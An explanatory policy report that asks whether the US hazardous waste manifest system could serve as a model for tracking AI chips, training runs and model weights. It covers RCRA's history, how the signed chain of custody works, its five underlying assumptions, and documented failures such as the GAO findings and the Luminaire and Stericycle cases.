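# Could a hazardous waste manifest system track AI chips, training runs and model weights?

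## The waste manifest and the three things AI policy might track

In the United States, a hazardous waste manifest is a form that travels with a shipment of hazardous waste from the site that produced it to the facility that will treat, store or dispose of it. Each party that takes charge of the waste signs the form and keeps a copy. Congress required the manifest in the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 (RCRA). The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) hazardous waste rules took effect in November 1980.

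Governments now also want to know who holds specialised AI chips, who is using them to train large models, and who has copies of those models. The manifest system has tracked hazardous waste through private hands for more than forty years, so its record is relevant to whether paperwork could do the same for AI.

### Why Congress passed RCRA

Until the mid-1970s, local governments were mostly responsible for waste in the United States, and they handled it badly. In *The New Federal Role in Solid Waste Management* (1977), William Kovacs and John Klucsik counted more than 18,500 known land disposal sites, of which an estimated 5,600 complied with state rules. Federal clean air and clean water laws had closed off two popular ways of getting rid of waste, burning it and dumping it at sea, so about 90 percent of the country's waste went onto the land.

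A small part of that waste was dangerous enough to do lasting damage. An EPA survey of eight industries found 37 million tons of it, and the national total was certainly larger. Kovacs and Klucsik listed some of the consequences. At one site, chemical and biological pollutants reached the groundwater that 40,000 people drank. Officials quarantined 20,000 cattle after roadside spills and careless disposal of the chemical hexachlorobenzene. Twenty people suffered permanent lung damage from a leaking gas canister that its manufacturer had thrown away.

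Congress regulated hazardous waste directly, largely for economic reasons. Household rubbish contains metal, glass and fuel that somebody may want to buy, so Congress relied on grants and planning to manage it. Hazardous waste had few buyers. Kovacs and Klucsik explained that without regulation, improper disposal would remain cheaper for its owner.

Congress passed the bill in a rush at the end of the session. Committee staff negotiated the final text over a weekend, the House received it minutes before the debate, and members voted 369 to 8 for a compromise that none of them had read. President Gerald Ford signed it on October 21, 1976. The Act's only provisions on the manifest are a definition and a few clauses, and EPA's later regulations supply nearly all the detail on how it works.

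### Cradle to grave, and the three parties

EPA describes the hazardous waste programme as control "from cradle to grave", meaning from the moment a waste is created until its final disposal. The manifest covers only the journey, when the waste is out of its producer's sight and has not yet reached anyone equipped to deal with it. Congress defined the manifest as the form that identifies a waste's quantity, composition, origin, route and destination while it is in transit. A company that treats its waste on its own premises needs no manifest for it, and the receiving facility keeps its own records of what happens to a shipment after it arrives.

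Three parties carry the duties:

- The **generator** is the site that produces the waste, such as a chemical plant. It starts the manifest and names the facility where the waste must go.
- The **transporter** carries the waste and may deliver it only to the facility that the generator named.
- The **receiving facility** treats, stores or disposes of the waste under a government permit. On arrival it signs the manifest and, as EPA's *Hazardous Waste Manifest System* describes, returns a signed copy to the generator.

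Kovacs and Klucsik called this a "trip-ticket system", a fair comparison. The signatures carry legal weight because the Act made it a crime to knowingly make a false statement on a manifest, punishable by a fine of up to $25,000 for each day of violation, up to a year in prison, or both.

For most of its history the system ran on paper, and regulators had no single national collection of the forms. EPA opened a national database, e-Manifest, on June 30, 2018. Receiving facilities must now submit every manifest to it, and the public can generally see the data 90 days after the waste arrives, according to EPA's *e-Manifest Fact Sheet* (2022). EPA still accepts paper manifests, but in March 2026 it proposed to stop doing so 24 months after a final rule, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

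### Chips, training runs and model weights

AI policy could apply this kind of tracking to chips, which are goods, to training runs, which are activities, and to model weights, which are files. People in the field describe all three as "dual-use", an export-control term for items that have both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones.

**AI chips** are processors built for training or running large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and companies install them by the thousand in data centres. They are dual-use because the same chip can help train a translation tool or a system for finding weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips, above all to China, but smugglers have moved them there anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that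 Representative Bill Foster wanted tracking technology in the chips because of this smuggling. Another reason to track chips is that building a leading model takes a great many of them, so a list of large holders is also a rough list of who could build one.

**A training run** is the long computation that produces a model. It is usually measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ operations and GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. A run is dual-use because the model it produces is, and a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. Governments used to learn of new models when companies announced them. Several now want advance notice of the largest runs, and some laws impose duties for runs above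 a set amount of compute.

**Model weights** are the numbers that a model learns during training, saved as a file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, change it or pass it on. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) gives the standard account of why models are dual-use: a system that helps design drugs may also help make a new pathogen. It adds that models spread cheaply once their weights are out. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone may download these open-weight models. When developers keep weights private, governments worry that criminals or foreign intelligence services will steal them.

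### The question

Could signed transfer records, checked against each other, show where these things are and who is answerable for them?

A signed record commits a named party to a statement that a court can later hold against it. Comparing the sender's record with the receiver's means the system doesn't rely only on one firm's honesty. A tracking system can fail to show where something is and still show who is responsible for it. If a crate of chips disappears from a warehouse, the signatures won't show where it went, but the last one will identify the company that has to explain the loss.

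Belfield's proposal for chips relies on this. It calls for a "chain of custody", a record of who is responsible for each chip. If a chip goes astray, the last recorded holder takes the blame. This is meant to give every company in the chain a reason to vet its customers carefully. Whether it changes behaviour depends on how much the holder stands to lose and whether the holder still exists when investigators try to contact it.

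### Tracking, licensing, testing and bans

Discussions of AI regulation often run tracking together with three other tools. RCRA is useful here because the Act keeps them in separate sections.

Licensing means permission in advance. A waste facility needs a permit before it can operate, and this permit is separate from the manifests it signs and falls under a different section of the Act. In AI, the clearest example is export licensing. Tom's Hardware reported on draft US rules that would require licences for AI chip exports worldwide, with a simplified review for small batches, preclearance for medium-sized deployments and negotiations between governments for the largest clusters. Rules like these control who may have chips, but they do not by themselves show whether the chips stayed with the buyer who received the licence.

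Testing establishes what a thing is or can do. RCRA required EPA to set criteria for deciding which wastes are hazardous, taking account of toxicity, persistence in nature and build-up in living tissue. The manifest uses the resulting classification, for example to record that a drum contains a listed solvent. For AI the counterpart is safety evaluation, in which testers examine whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Even a perfect record of who holds a model's weights would not show whether the model is safe. Belfield treats safety tests, and government decisions about release that might rest on them, as a separate stage from notification and from audits of data centres.

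RCRA gave EPA no authority to limit how much hazardous waste a company creates because, as Kovacs and Klucsik recount, Congress feared that such a power would harm the production of useful goods. A generator could fill in its manifests correctly and still produce more waste every year. Some AI proposals go further and would use tracking to enforce a ban. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which sets out how a worldwide pause in AI development might work, includes a chain of custody for chips so that regulators could find hidden computing clusters. The same records could also be useful to a government that does not want a pause.

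The four tools can be used separately, but tracking depends on the others for much of its effect. A waste manifest must name a facility with a permit, so delivery to any other address is a violation. Without permits, the form would record where the waste went, but no destination would be a violation. Anyone who designs a manifest for AI must therefore first decide which recipients are acceptable, and for chips the export rules supply at least a partial answer. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that a register of frontier models (the most advanced ones at a given time) is part of the legal infrastructure governments need to write and apply rules, and is worth building in its own right.

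Actual bills cross these boundaries. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the proposed Chip Security Act would let the Secretary of Commerce monitor chips after export, which is tracking. It would also open the way to requiring features that resist tampering or throttle a chip's functions. Throttling is a means of control, so an argument for monitoring does not automatically justify it.

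### Whether anyone has proposed a manifest for AI

Nobody appears to have proposed a waste-style manifest for AI by name. The closest proposals are chain-of-custody schemes for chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would register each high-performance chip at the factory and have certified third parties audit the facilities that house them, but it concedes that without credible verification the system could become "symbolic rather than operational". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would have firms document the transfer and storage of components along the chip supply chain. Both schemes closely resemble a manifest, but neither is modeled on the waste system.

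Writers on AI have mostly looked for precedents outside hazardous waste. Belfield borrows from the international control of nuclear material. In an early article in the magazine Asterisk, Balwit argued for a chip registry by pointing to existing records of fissile material, company shares and cars. Maas's survey for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, covers 55 analogies for AI. Pollution appears twice, once for the energy and materials that AI consumes and once for its effects on the quality of online information, but waste tracking does not appear. This is only weak evidence that writers have overlooked it, since the survey collects descriptions of what AI is like and does not try to list every regulatory model.

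The comparison with hazardous waste is therefore an analogy to be tested. Maas warns that an analogy can mislead by missing a key trait of the new technology or assuming traits it lacks, and that the mistake becomes harmful once it is written into law. In one of the survey's examples, the United States set export thresholds for high-performance computers in the 1990s as though the technology would not advance.

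Hazardous waste has three traits to check for in chips, training runs and model weights: it is physical, its owner wants to be rid of it, and it can be in only one place at a time. A chip is physical too, but buyers compete for it. A training run never changes hands, and a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original file in place.

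## How a signed chain of custody works, and the five assumptions behind it

Suppose a factory in Ohio has filled twenty steel drums with spent solvent from cleaning metal parts. Each full drum weighs about 400 pounds, so the load weighs about 8,000 pounds. The factory can't treat the solvent on site, so it hires a trucking company to take the drums to an incinerator with a hazardous waste permit.

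### From the factory to the incinerator

The factory needs an EPA identification number, a twelve-character code assigned to one physical site, before the drums can leave. The trucking company and the incinerator need their own numbers. EPA's *Frequent Questions about e-Manifest* explains that the rule covers even one-off waste, such as the residue of a chemical spill, although regulators can issue an emergency number over the phone.

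The factory then fills in a manifest. A paper form comes with a preprinted tracking number, which has nine digits and a three-letter suffix according to *New Uniform Hazardous Waste Manifest*, a guide from the waste disposal company WM. Only EPA-approved printers may produce the forms, and no two forms should have the same number.

EPA's *Hazardous Waste Manifest Instructions* (2020) explain how to fill in each box of the form. The factory enters the names and identification numbers of all three companies, and an emergency phone number that someone will answer at any hour while the drums are in transit. It gives the solvent's official shipping name, hazard class and waste codes. Then it enters the number of containers (20), their type (metal drums) and the total quantity (8,000 pounds). The quantity must be a measurement or reasonable estimate of what is in the drums, not the sum of their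 capacities. The form doesn't require a serial number for each drum, although the factory may write bar codes in the space for special instructions.

A factory employee signs and dates the generator's certification. The driver then signs and dates the form to acknowledge taking the drums. The driver can't lawfully skip this step, because *The manifest system*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), forbids transporters to accept hazardous waste without a signed manifest. The factory keeps the bottom copy, and the others travel with the load. If a second trucking company takes over, one of its employees signs too.

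At the incinerator, an employee compares the drums with the form, notes any differences and signs. For most of the system's history, the incinerator then mailed a signed copy back to the factory. Since January 22, 2025, it no longer has to mail copies to most waste generators. They must instead register with EPA's e-Manifest database and collect their copies there. The incinerator has 30 days from delivery to submit a paper manifest to the database.

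The factory can now compare two copies of the same numbered form. Its own copy has the driver's signature, and the final copy also has the incinerator's. If the two match, the paperwork for the twenty drums is complete.

### When the copies do not match

Three reports cover shipments that go wrong. EPA's *Integrating e-Manifest With Hazardous Waste Exports and Other Manifest-Related Reports* (2024), known as the Third Rule, changed the deadlines for two of them.

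| Report | Who files it | When it is due | Deadline before January 22, 2025 | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception report | Generator | No signed final copy has come back | Large generators: make inquiries at day 35, report at day 45. Small generators: report at day 60 | Large generators: make inquiries at day 45. Both: report at day 60 |
| Discrepancy report | Receiving facility | The load differs significantly from the manifest and the parties cannot resolve it | 15 days after receipt | 20 days after receipt |
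| Unmanifested waste report | Receiving facility | Waste arrives without a manifest | 15 days after receipt | 15 days after receipt |

The deadlines for an exception report run from the day the first transporter accepts the waste. The factory is a large generator if it produces at least 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month, and its twenty drums weigh more than three times that. If it has no signed copy of the manifest by day 45, it must contact the trucking company or the incinerator to ask where the drums are. If it still has none on day 60, it must send regulators an exception report, made up of its own copy of the manifest and an account of its search.

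Paper forms had made the older limits of 35 and 45 days awkward. An incinerator could take its full 30 days to submit the form, and staff at EPA's processing centre then needed time to enter the data. A factory could therefore reach day 35 without a copy even though its drums had arrived promptly. EPA first proposed 40 and 50 days, then settled on 45 and 60 after commenters asked for a single reporting deadline for generators of every size. Two commenters opposed any extension. One said electronic manifests should make problems quicker to find, and the other expected receiving facilities to put off their data entry. They had a point, because the extra time is meant for processing forms but the same 60 days apply when a load has really gone missing.

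State rules can also lag behind federal ones. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Exception report for small quantity generators and large quantity generators* (2025) still had the 35- and 45-day limits in March 2025, six weeks after the federal change. Ohio raised them to 45 and 60 days on January 16, 2026.

The incinerator files a discrepancy report when what arrives differs significantly from what the manifest lists and the difference can't be resolved in time. Any change in the number of containers is significant, such as nineteen drums arriving instead of twenty. For a bulk load, such as a tanker of solvent, the weight has to be off by about 10 percent. A difference in type counts if inspection or analysis would reveal it, for example if the drums hold acid instead of solvent. The incinerator must first try to resolve the discrepancy with the factory or the trucking company, and it reports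 only if they haven't done so by day 20. Some facilities' permits still set the limit at 15 days.

A lot of material can go missing within the weight tolerance. EPA once answered a question about a shipment of 500 drums that were listed at 450 pounds each but arrived weighing 430 pounds each, leaving the load 10,000 pounds short. EPA said no federal discrepancy report was necessary, because the count was right and the shortfall was under 10 percent, though it noted that some states might require one. Some tolerance is unavoidable when the form accepts estimates, but it makes the manifest much better at detecting a missing drum than waste missing from inside the drums.

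While drafting the Third Rule, EPA considered abolishing discrepancy reports and letting companies correct the database between themselves. State regulators objected that this would fail when the generator and the receiving facility disagreed. They also expected to spend a lot of time searching routine corrections for signs of a serious problem. EPA kept the report, which it described as crucial evidence in such disputes.

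The unmanifested waste report covers drums that arrive at the incinerator without a manifest. EPA expected about 491 of these reports over two years, against roughly 4.9 million manifests, or about one for every ten thousand. That figure doesn't measure how much waste travels without paperwork, because drums dumped in a field never reach a facility that could report them. EPA had also planned to charge the receiving facility $6 per report, the same as for an electronic manifest, but dropped the idea after commenters warned that facilities would stop reporting.

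### Paper, hybrid and electronic manifests

Since December 1, 2025, companies have had to file nearly all of these reports electronically, but almost every shipment still travels with a paper manifest. EPA's *Paper Manifest Sunset Rule* (2026), which proposes to end paper manifests, puts the electronic share at under 1 percent. A fully electronic manifest starts in EPA's database, and each party signs it there, so the factory can use one only if the trucking company and the incinerator can also sign electronically. A hybrid manifest partly solves this problem by letting the factory sign in ink. The trucking company starts the manifest electronically and prints a copy for the factory to sign, and everyone after that signs electronically.

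This matters a lot when drums go missing. An electronic manifest puts the shipping date in the database from the start, so EPA can flag an overdue delivery. With a paper manifest, EPA has no record of the shipment until the incinerator uploads the completed form, which never happens if the drums don't arrive. The factory's own copy may then be the only evidence outside the trucking company that the shipment existed, and EPA will not learn of the shipment until the factory files an exception report.

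### What each signature certifies

The factory's signature is mainly a statement about what is in the drums. The employee who signs declares that the contents are "fully and accurately described" and properly packaged, marked and labelled for transport. The factory is the right party to make this statement because it knows what it used the solvent for. However, a contractor that prepares the shipment can sign instead, either as the "offeror" or on the factory's behalf.

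The driver signs and dates the form to acknowledge taking the waste it describes. The instructions for the signature box don't call for opening or testing a drum, so the signature is good evidence of who had the drums that day but weak evidence of what was in them. The record of who had them also has gaps. When several railways carry a load in turn, only the first has to sign, and the manifest doesn't identify the others. Since 2023, EPA has also let a registered colleague sign an electronic manifest for a worker in the field, so the person who signs may never have seen the drums. The colleague has up to 24 hours to sign, or until the waste moves on to the next company if that happens sooner.

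The incinerator's signature, the easiest to misread, is only a "certification of receipt" on EPA's *Uniform Hazardous Waste Manifest* (2018), subject to any discrepancies noted higher up the form. It does not certify that the incinerator has tested the solvent and agreed to keep it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of the manifest system* lets a facility sign before it completes any waste analysis its procedures include. Staff do make quick checks on arrival, such as looking at the liquid's colour or measuring its density, which the industry calls fingerprint analysis. But an employee can sign for twenty drums on Monday, and the laboratory can find on Thursday that three contain something else.

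The incinerator may then refuse those three, but it must send them on under a new manifest that its staff start and sign as the shipper. If it turns away the whole load at the gate, an employee signs the same receipt box and notes the rejection on the form. The drums then go to another facility or back to the factory, where someone signs for them. The form can therefore carry the incinerator's signature for a load it refused.

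The manifest covers only the journey, so no signature on it certifies that anyone has burned the solvent. The closest entry is a code that the incinerator's operator enters for how the waste will be managed.

### Why EPA calls the system self-enforcing

EPA's *Supporting Statement For Information Collection Request (ICR) Number 0801.22* (2017), which justifies the paperwork to the White House budget office, describes the manifest system as a "self-enforcing mechanism". The companies involved check on each other, and EPA does not ordinarily step in unless waste fails to reach its destination in time.

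No agency could follow every truck, because the manifest rules apply to more than 106,000 businesses under federal law and almost as many again under state law. But each factory has to track only its own shipments. It knows when the drums left and where they were going, so it can easily notice a missing copy. EPA explicitly requires this monitoring, along with exception reporting. The factory also has a financial motive, since it can remain liable for waste that ends up in the wrong place.

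Calling the system "self-enforcing" is still generous. Inspectors review manifests when they visit a site, but between visits regulators depend on companies to report problems that may embarrass them or expose them to penalties. The system's early record gives some reason to doubt that this works. When the congressional auditor GAO looked at four states in 1985, none could name a case of illegal disposal that an exception report had uncovered, according to its report *Illegal Disposal Of Hazardous Waste*.

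### The five assumptions

A manifest is meant to make it hard for a waste producer to lose a load, or let someone else lose it, without leaving a visible gap in the records. It does this only if five conditions are met: coverage, identity, independence, continuity and response. These are the conditions to check before applying the design to chips, training runs or model weights.

**Coverage** means that regulators know everyone who has to file. If the factory never registers and a haulier takes the drums away without a manifest, there is no copy to go missing. Inspectors won't notice either, since they work from lists of known sites. The unmanifested waste report can catch some of these shipments, but only if the haulier takes the drums to a facility that obeys the rules. Some gaps are deliberate. Federal law generally exempts households and very small generators, on the view that tracking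 every tin of paint thinner would cost more than it is worth. This exemption is reasonable as long as the small amounts stay small in total and larger producers can't pass themselves off as small ones.

**Identity** means that each record matches one distinct thing, and that this thing can be in only one place. A drum can't be in two places, so if the incinerator has all twenty, the factory has none of them, and a receipt at one end also proves absence at the other. That is why the form needs only a count and a description, without serial numbers. If the factory could make a perfect duplicate of each drum before the truck arrived, every signature would be true and the copies of the form would match, yet twenty drums of solvent would still be sitting behind the factory. A more ordinary failure is substitution, in which the wrong twenty drums arrive. A count can't detect this, so the incinerator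 has to rely on fingerprint tests and laboratory analysis.

The incinerator's signature is useful only if it comes from someone with no reason to cover for the factory or the driver, an assumption called **independence**. Normally the incinerator has a reason to be careful, because it is answerable for every drum it signs for. If the trucking company secretly owns the incinerator, that reason may disappear. If the driver forges the signature, as happened in cases that GAO reviewed, the incinerator was never involved. The factory would then have a complete set of signatures and no cause to inquire on day 45, and few people there would recognize the incinerator employee's handwriting. Comparing two documents is a real check only if separate parties produced them, and that can't be established from the documents alone.

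**Continuity** means that the link between the record and the waste survives when someone splits, mixes or changes the load. Federal regulations (eCFR) let a transporter keep containers at a transfer facility for up to ten days without meeting the usual storage requirements, and combine the contents of several containers into a new one. Nobody has to sign when drums enter or leave the facility unless a different company takes charge of them. Suppose the trucking company pumps the factory's solvent into a tank with solvent from four other sites. The incinerator can no longer count twenty drums and can check only the weight and a blended sample. If the blend contains something toxic, the sample won't show which of the five sites it came from. When the incinerator sends rejected drums on under a new manifest, the link to the original shipment depends on someone copying the old tracking number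 into the box for special instructions.

The last condition is **response**, meaning that somebody has to notice the gap and have a reason to act on it. Suppose the twenty drums never arrive. The employee who filed the factory's copy has changed jobs, and day 60 passes without a report. Or the factory does report, and the notice goes unread in a state office that has no investigator to send. EPA was evidently aware of the second risk, because it delayed electronic reporting until December 2025 partly to arrange with the states for reports to reach enforcement staff at once. Even if everyone does their job, the solvent could be in a river before any official hears that the drums are missing, which may be two months after they left.

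A failure of response at least leaves evidence. Generators must keep their manifests for three years, so an inspector who goes through them can find the copy that has no match. If coverage has failed, there are no manifests to inspect, and if independence has failed, all the copies match and the inspector has no reason to look further.

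## Forged and unchecked manifests: what the waste system failed to detect

In June 1983, the chairman of a House subcommittee asked GAO to investigate illegal dumping of hazardous waste, suspecting that weak transport rules were one of the main causes. The manifest had been required for less than three years. GAO studied California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which together had about a quarter of the country's waste handlers. It asked for every case of illegal disposal since December 1980 that had led to charges by the end of 1983.

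Of GAO's 36 cases, 24 came from Los Angeles County, the only part of California it covered. Illinois and New Jersey had six each, and Massachusetts had none. Generators were accused in 27 cases and transporters in nine.

### How the 36 cases came to light

In 34 of the 36 cases, the authorities learned of the dumping from a tip. Sixteen tips were complaints from citizens, such as one about smelly liquid running into the street from a metal-plating firm. Thirteen came from police officers, road workers or other public employees, and five came from current or former employees of the companies involved. A hazardous waste inspector found the remaining two cases while following up complaints about other businesses.

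Routine inspections did no better than exception reports. The four states carried out about 2,800 inspections of generators and transporters in fiscal year 1983, but GAO found no case in its review period where a routine inspection had exposed illegal disposal. Inspectors used checklists covering packaging, labelling and paperwork. State officials told GAO that a company that took some care to hide the evidence would probably pass.

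These results are bad, but "none of 36" overstates the manifest's failure. All 27 accused generators had stored or dumped waste outside the system, without a permit, a manifest or both, so exception reports could not have exposed them. The nine transporter cases are a fairer test, but a very small sample. Even if exception reports normally exposed one transporter case in four, nine cases picked at random would include none exposed that way about 7.5 percent of the time. In February 1984, just after the cut-off date, Illinois did indict a transporter partly on the strength of an exception report.

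The heavy reliance on tips may also reflect where GAO looked. Two-thirds of its sample came from Los Angeles County, which had a unit of 22 professionals who answered complaints as well as inspecting businesses. Hammitt and Reuter's 1988 report for the research institute RAND, *Measuring and Deterring Illegal Disposal of Hazardous Waste*, cited a less lopsided count by the criminologist Donald Rebovich. Of the criminal cases whose source Rebovich could identify, 53 percent had started with a tip from a citizen or an employee and 23 percent with a state inspection, so inspections evidently could find serious offences.

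### Why there were so few exception reports

The four states had received only 26 exception reports, while their generators prepared about 152,000 manifests a year. The report counts cover a different period in each state, so dividing one total by the other would not give a reliable reporting rate.

| State | Exception reports | Period covered | Manifests in a typical year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | June 1981 to October 1983 | 60,000 |
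| Illinois | 5 | May 1982 to December 1983 | 42,000 |
| New Jersey | 16 | May 1982 to December 1983 | 26,000 |
| Massachusetts | 3 | November 1982 to December 1983 | 24,000 |

Adjusting for the length of each period gives roughly one report for every 11,000 manifests. The rate was about one in 2,700 in New Jersey and about one in 70,000 in California. Californian generators probably weren't reporting, since it is hard to believe that shipments went astray 25 times as often in New Jersey. One state official suspected that some generators didn't know they had to report, because California's own regulations left out the requirement.

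Many generators also seem not to have compared the returned copies with their originals. Seven state inspectors interviewed by GAO estimated that anywhere from 10 to 50 percent of generators skipped this step. They based their estimates mostly on how companies filed the copies. Some stapled the returned copy to the original, while others kept the two sets in separate files and apparently never compared them. A consultant's study for EPA reported more direct evidence from Oregon, where the state matched copies itself and found 30 shipments for which the receiving facility hadn't sent the state a copy. In most of these cases, the generator hadn't received a copy either and hadn't filed an exception report.

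EPA's own explanation was that generators didn't want to report a cheap transporter. Small generators in particular had trouble finding anyone to take their waste. This is a problem for the manifest system, which EPA calls self-enforcing, because it relies on generators to report transporters they may need again.

States were uneven in handling the reports that did arrive. The California official responsible for them remembered sending two to field offices but didn't know which offices or what had happened next. In Illinois, one report had been waiting for 17 weeks when GAO visited. The manager there gave such reports low priority because he thought most of them reflected paperwork errors. He may have been right, since Massachusetts and New Jersey followed up on their reports and found clerical mistakes and similar problems but no dumping.

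States tried to avoid relying on the generators by matching copies on their own computers. After 11 months, California's system had received about 121,000 manifests. Some 31,000 had no match, and another 39,000 were unresolved because their data were incomplete or wrong. Most of the mismatches that staff looked into came from administrative errors, such as a company forgetting to send the state its copy, and a real violation would have been easy to miss among them. Massachusetts didn't have the staff to investigate every mismatch and looked at them only when it already had a complaint or an enforcement case. None of the states could name an illegal disposal that the computers had found.

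### Waste that never had a manifest

Most hazardous waste never leaves the site where it is produced, so no manifest covers it. An EPA survey estimated that federally regulated generators produced 264 million metric tons in 1981 and handled 96 percent of it on site. The biggest producers tended to have their own treatment plants or disposal sites, while the more numerous small ones paid someone to take the waste away. So 84 percent of generators shipped at least some waste, but the manifest covered only the roughly 4 percent of the tonnage that left its producers' control, which was still more than 10 million tons a year.

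On-site handling requires a permit, but nobody outside the company counted this waste. A generator could therefore send half its waste to an incinerator with accurate manifests and pour the rest down a drain. None of the 36 cases involved charges of this kind, though GAO warned that the system was vulnerable to it.

All four states told GAO that the obvious remedy, checking how much waste each company produces, was impractical. New Jersey's head of field operations thought it would take a full-time engineer or auditor at every site. His counterpart in Illinois said it would take round-the-clock surveillance, with someone weighing everything that went into and came out of the production line. Company records wouldn't be a reliable check, because a firm that lied about its waste would probably lie about its production too. EPA added that records for high-volume production lines were usually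 at most 70 percent accurate, so a dishonest company wouldn't need to falsify them.

Hammitt and Reuter explained why national totals don't help either. In principle, the amount of waste dumped is the amount produced minus the amount legally disposed of. But if companies dump 1 percent of all waste, a 1 percent error in the production figure would be as large as the amount dumped. Estimates of how much waste a single state produced differed by a factor of ten or more.

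#### Companies that never registered

Of the 27 generators in the GAO cases, 19 had never identified themselves to EPA or their state. They had no identification number and were on no inspector's list. Many were small, including a pool-cleaning company and several car repair shops, but at least eight had disposed of enough waste to fall under the federal rules. Prosecutors accused one of the 19, a film recovery business, of filling 171 trailers across nine sites with 16 million pounds of cyanide-contaminated film chips.

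EPA tried to identify every company that handled hazardous waste by writing to about 400,000 that might, and some 67,000 replied that they did. It then followed up on more than 12,000 facilities and found only about 200 that should have come forward, so it stopped looking. Illinois ran a similar check on 1,200 businesses and found two such businesses.

Los Angeles County got a very different result when it included small businesses. It searched state employment records for industries likely to produce hazardous waste, found about 18,000 businesses and licensed roughly 14,000 of them as generators. Half of the first 10,000 it inspected had no identification number.

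These results are compatible, because the federal rules at first exempted most generators that produced less than 1,000 kilograms a month. States could be stricter. Illinois and New Jersey set their limit at 100 kilograms, Massachusetts set its at 20, and California had no exemption. In 1984, Congress told EPA to bring generators of 100 to 1,000 kilograms a month under federal rules, including the manifest requirement, by March 1986. That closed much of the legal gap but gave regulators a large new group of companies to find.

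#### Small generators

Hammitt and Reuter interviewed about 40 officials and industry representatives in Los Angeles County, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, and collected the few surveys that existed. They concluded that small generators very probably dumped a larger share of their waste than large ones did. The surveys of small generators weren't encouraging:

- In North Hollywood, an estimated 5 to 28 percent of their waste went to improper places, mostly sewers and ordinary landfills.
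- In New Jersey, about 30 to 50 percent of them didn't use the manifests that the law required.
- Around San Francisco Bay, 57 percent disposed of at least some waste illegally. Half of the companies claimed not to know the rules.
- In Massachusetts, 25 of 36 small generators had an identification number, compared with 21 of 22 large ones.

The surveys used different questions and often had small samples, so the percentages can't be averaged. People also tend not to confess to crimes in surveys. The one published study of large generators used two methods to try to get around this. In one, companies answered questions about other companies. In the other, a random outcome hidden from the interviewer, such as a coin toss, decided whether the respondent answered the sensitive question or a harmless one. Both methods suggested that 10 to 15 percent of the companies had illegally disposed of some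 waste in the previous two years, which is well below most of the figures for small generators.

Registering a small generator didn't guarantee that its manifests were complete. Several of Hammitt and Reuter's sources described companies that disposed of part of their waste legally, so they would have documents to show an inspector, and dumped the rest. One waste haulier saw signs of this after raising its prices, when a dry cleaner whose equipment routinely produced 42 used filter cartridges a month began handing over only 21. The haulier could notice the shortfall because it knew roughly what the equipment produced, but an inspector with only the manifests would have seen regular shipments.

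Regulators also spent little time on these companies. According to a 1985 legislative report that Hammitt and Reuter cited, Massachusetts used 75 percent of its inspection resources on its 115 largest generators, visiting each four times a year. It inspected the remaining large generators about once every 15 years and set aside no resources for small ones. Pennsylvania left small generators to EPA, and its officials seemed to consider illegal disposal a much smaller problem than officials elsewhere did. Hammitt and Reuter suspected that these two facts were connected.

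### False receipts

In two of GAO's nine transporter cases, the generator had a signed copy of the manifest, but the signature was false. In one, an employee of the company that produced the waste worked with an outside accomplice to charge the company for transporting and disposing of at least 386 drums of paint sludge and solvents. The pair dumped the drums and forged the manifest to show that an approved facility had received them. The case ended with a seven-year prison sentence, the longest in the sample. In the other, a transporter left 77 drums of acids and solvents at a truck stop and forged documents to show that they had been delivered.

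A citizen's tip exposed one of these schemes. Investigators uncovered the other by tracing abandoned barrels back to the generator.

A transporter that also runs the receiving facility can falsify a manifest without imitating somebody else's signature. The two best-documented recent cases involved this arrangement.

#### Luminaire

Luminaire Environmental and Technologies collected old fluorescent light fittings in Minnesota. The fittings contained ballasts, which regulate the current. Many older ballasts contain polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic chemicals whose manufacture the United States banned in 1979. PCB waste falls under the Toxic Substances Control Act rather than RCRA, but it travels on the same manifest. Luminaire charged about 35 cents a pound, plus transport, to take the ballasts to its plant in Plymouth and dispose of the PCBs.

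From 2010 to 2015, an environmental company owned by John Miller sold many of its customers' PCB ballasts as scrap metal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants Sentenced For Fraud Scheme Involving Local Environmental Company’s Improper Disposal*, Miller had employees remove the warning labels from the containers and sell the ballasts to scrap yards. Employees then certified on the manifests that the ballasts had arrived at the plant, and mailed copies to customers and some state agencies. The company made more than $1 million from the fraud. The 2017 indictment, as reported by Freedman (2017), alleged that it handled only a small percentage of the ballasts as promised, to keep up appearances. In 2019, a federal judge sentenced Miller to three years in prison.

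EPA and the Hennepin County environmental department investigated the case. The Justice Department didn't state in its announcement what prompted the investigation. The manifests probably didn't, because customers and state agencies had both received copies showing a completed delivery.

#### Stericycle

Unlike the Luminaire fraud, which was deliberate, Stericycle's problem, at least at first, was repeatedly losing things. It was one of the country's largest hazardous waste companies, with more than 700 vehicles and over 90,000 customer locations. It ran 44 transfer facilities and 13 permitted receiving facilities, so its staff often signed for waste that its own drivers had delivered.

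According to the complaint in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Stericycle, Inc* (2025), which covers May 2014 to April 2020, Stericycle kept internal spreadsheets of "lost waste" and late manifests that listed thousands of missing shipments or forms. It told customers about a missing shipment only after they asked for their signed copy, often months after the pickup. Staff then guessed where the waste had gone. They told several customers who had sent waste to Rancho Cordova, California, that a plant in Rhode Island, more than 2,000 miles away, had "likely" processed it.

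Some of the guesses ended up on manifests. In April 2017, Stericycle collected waste medicine from a customer in California for delivery to its Indianapolis plant. The customer asked for the signed copy in June. Staff in Indianapolis noted that month, and again in August, that the container had never arrived. According to the complaint, a director told them to sign the manifest anyway and backdate it to the "date the waste would have been received." In 2019, a compliance manager similarly advised recording another missing container as received at the most likely location and sending the customer a copy.

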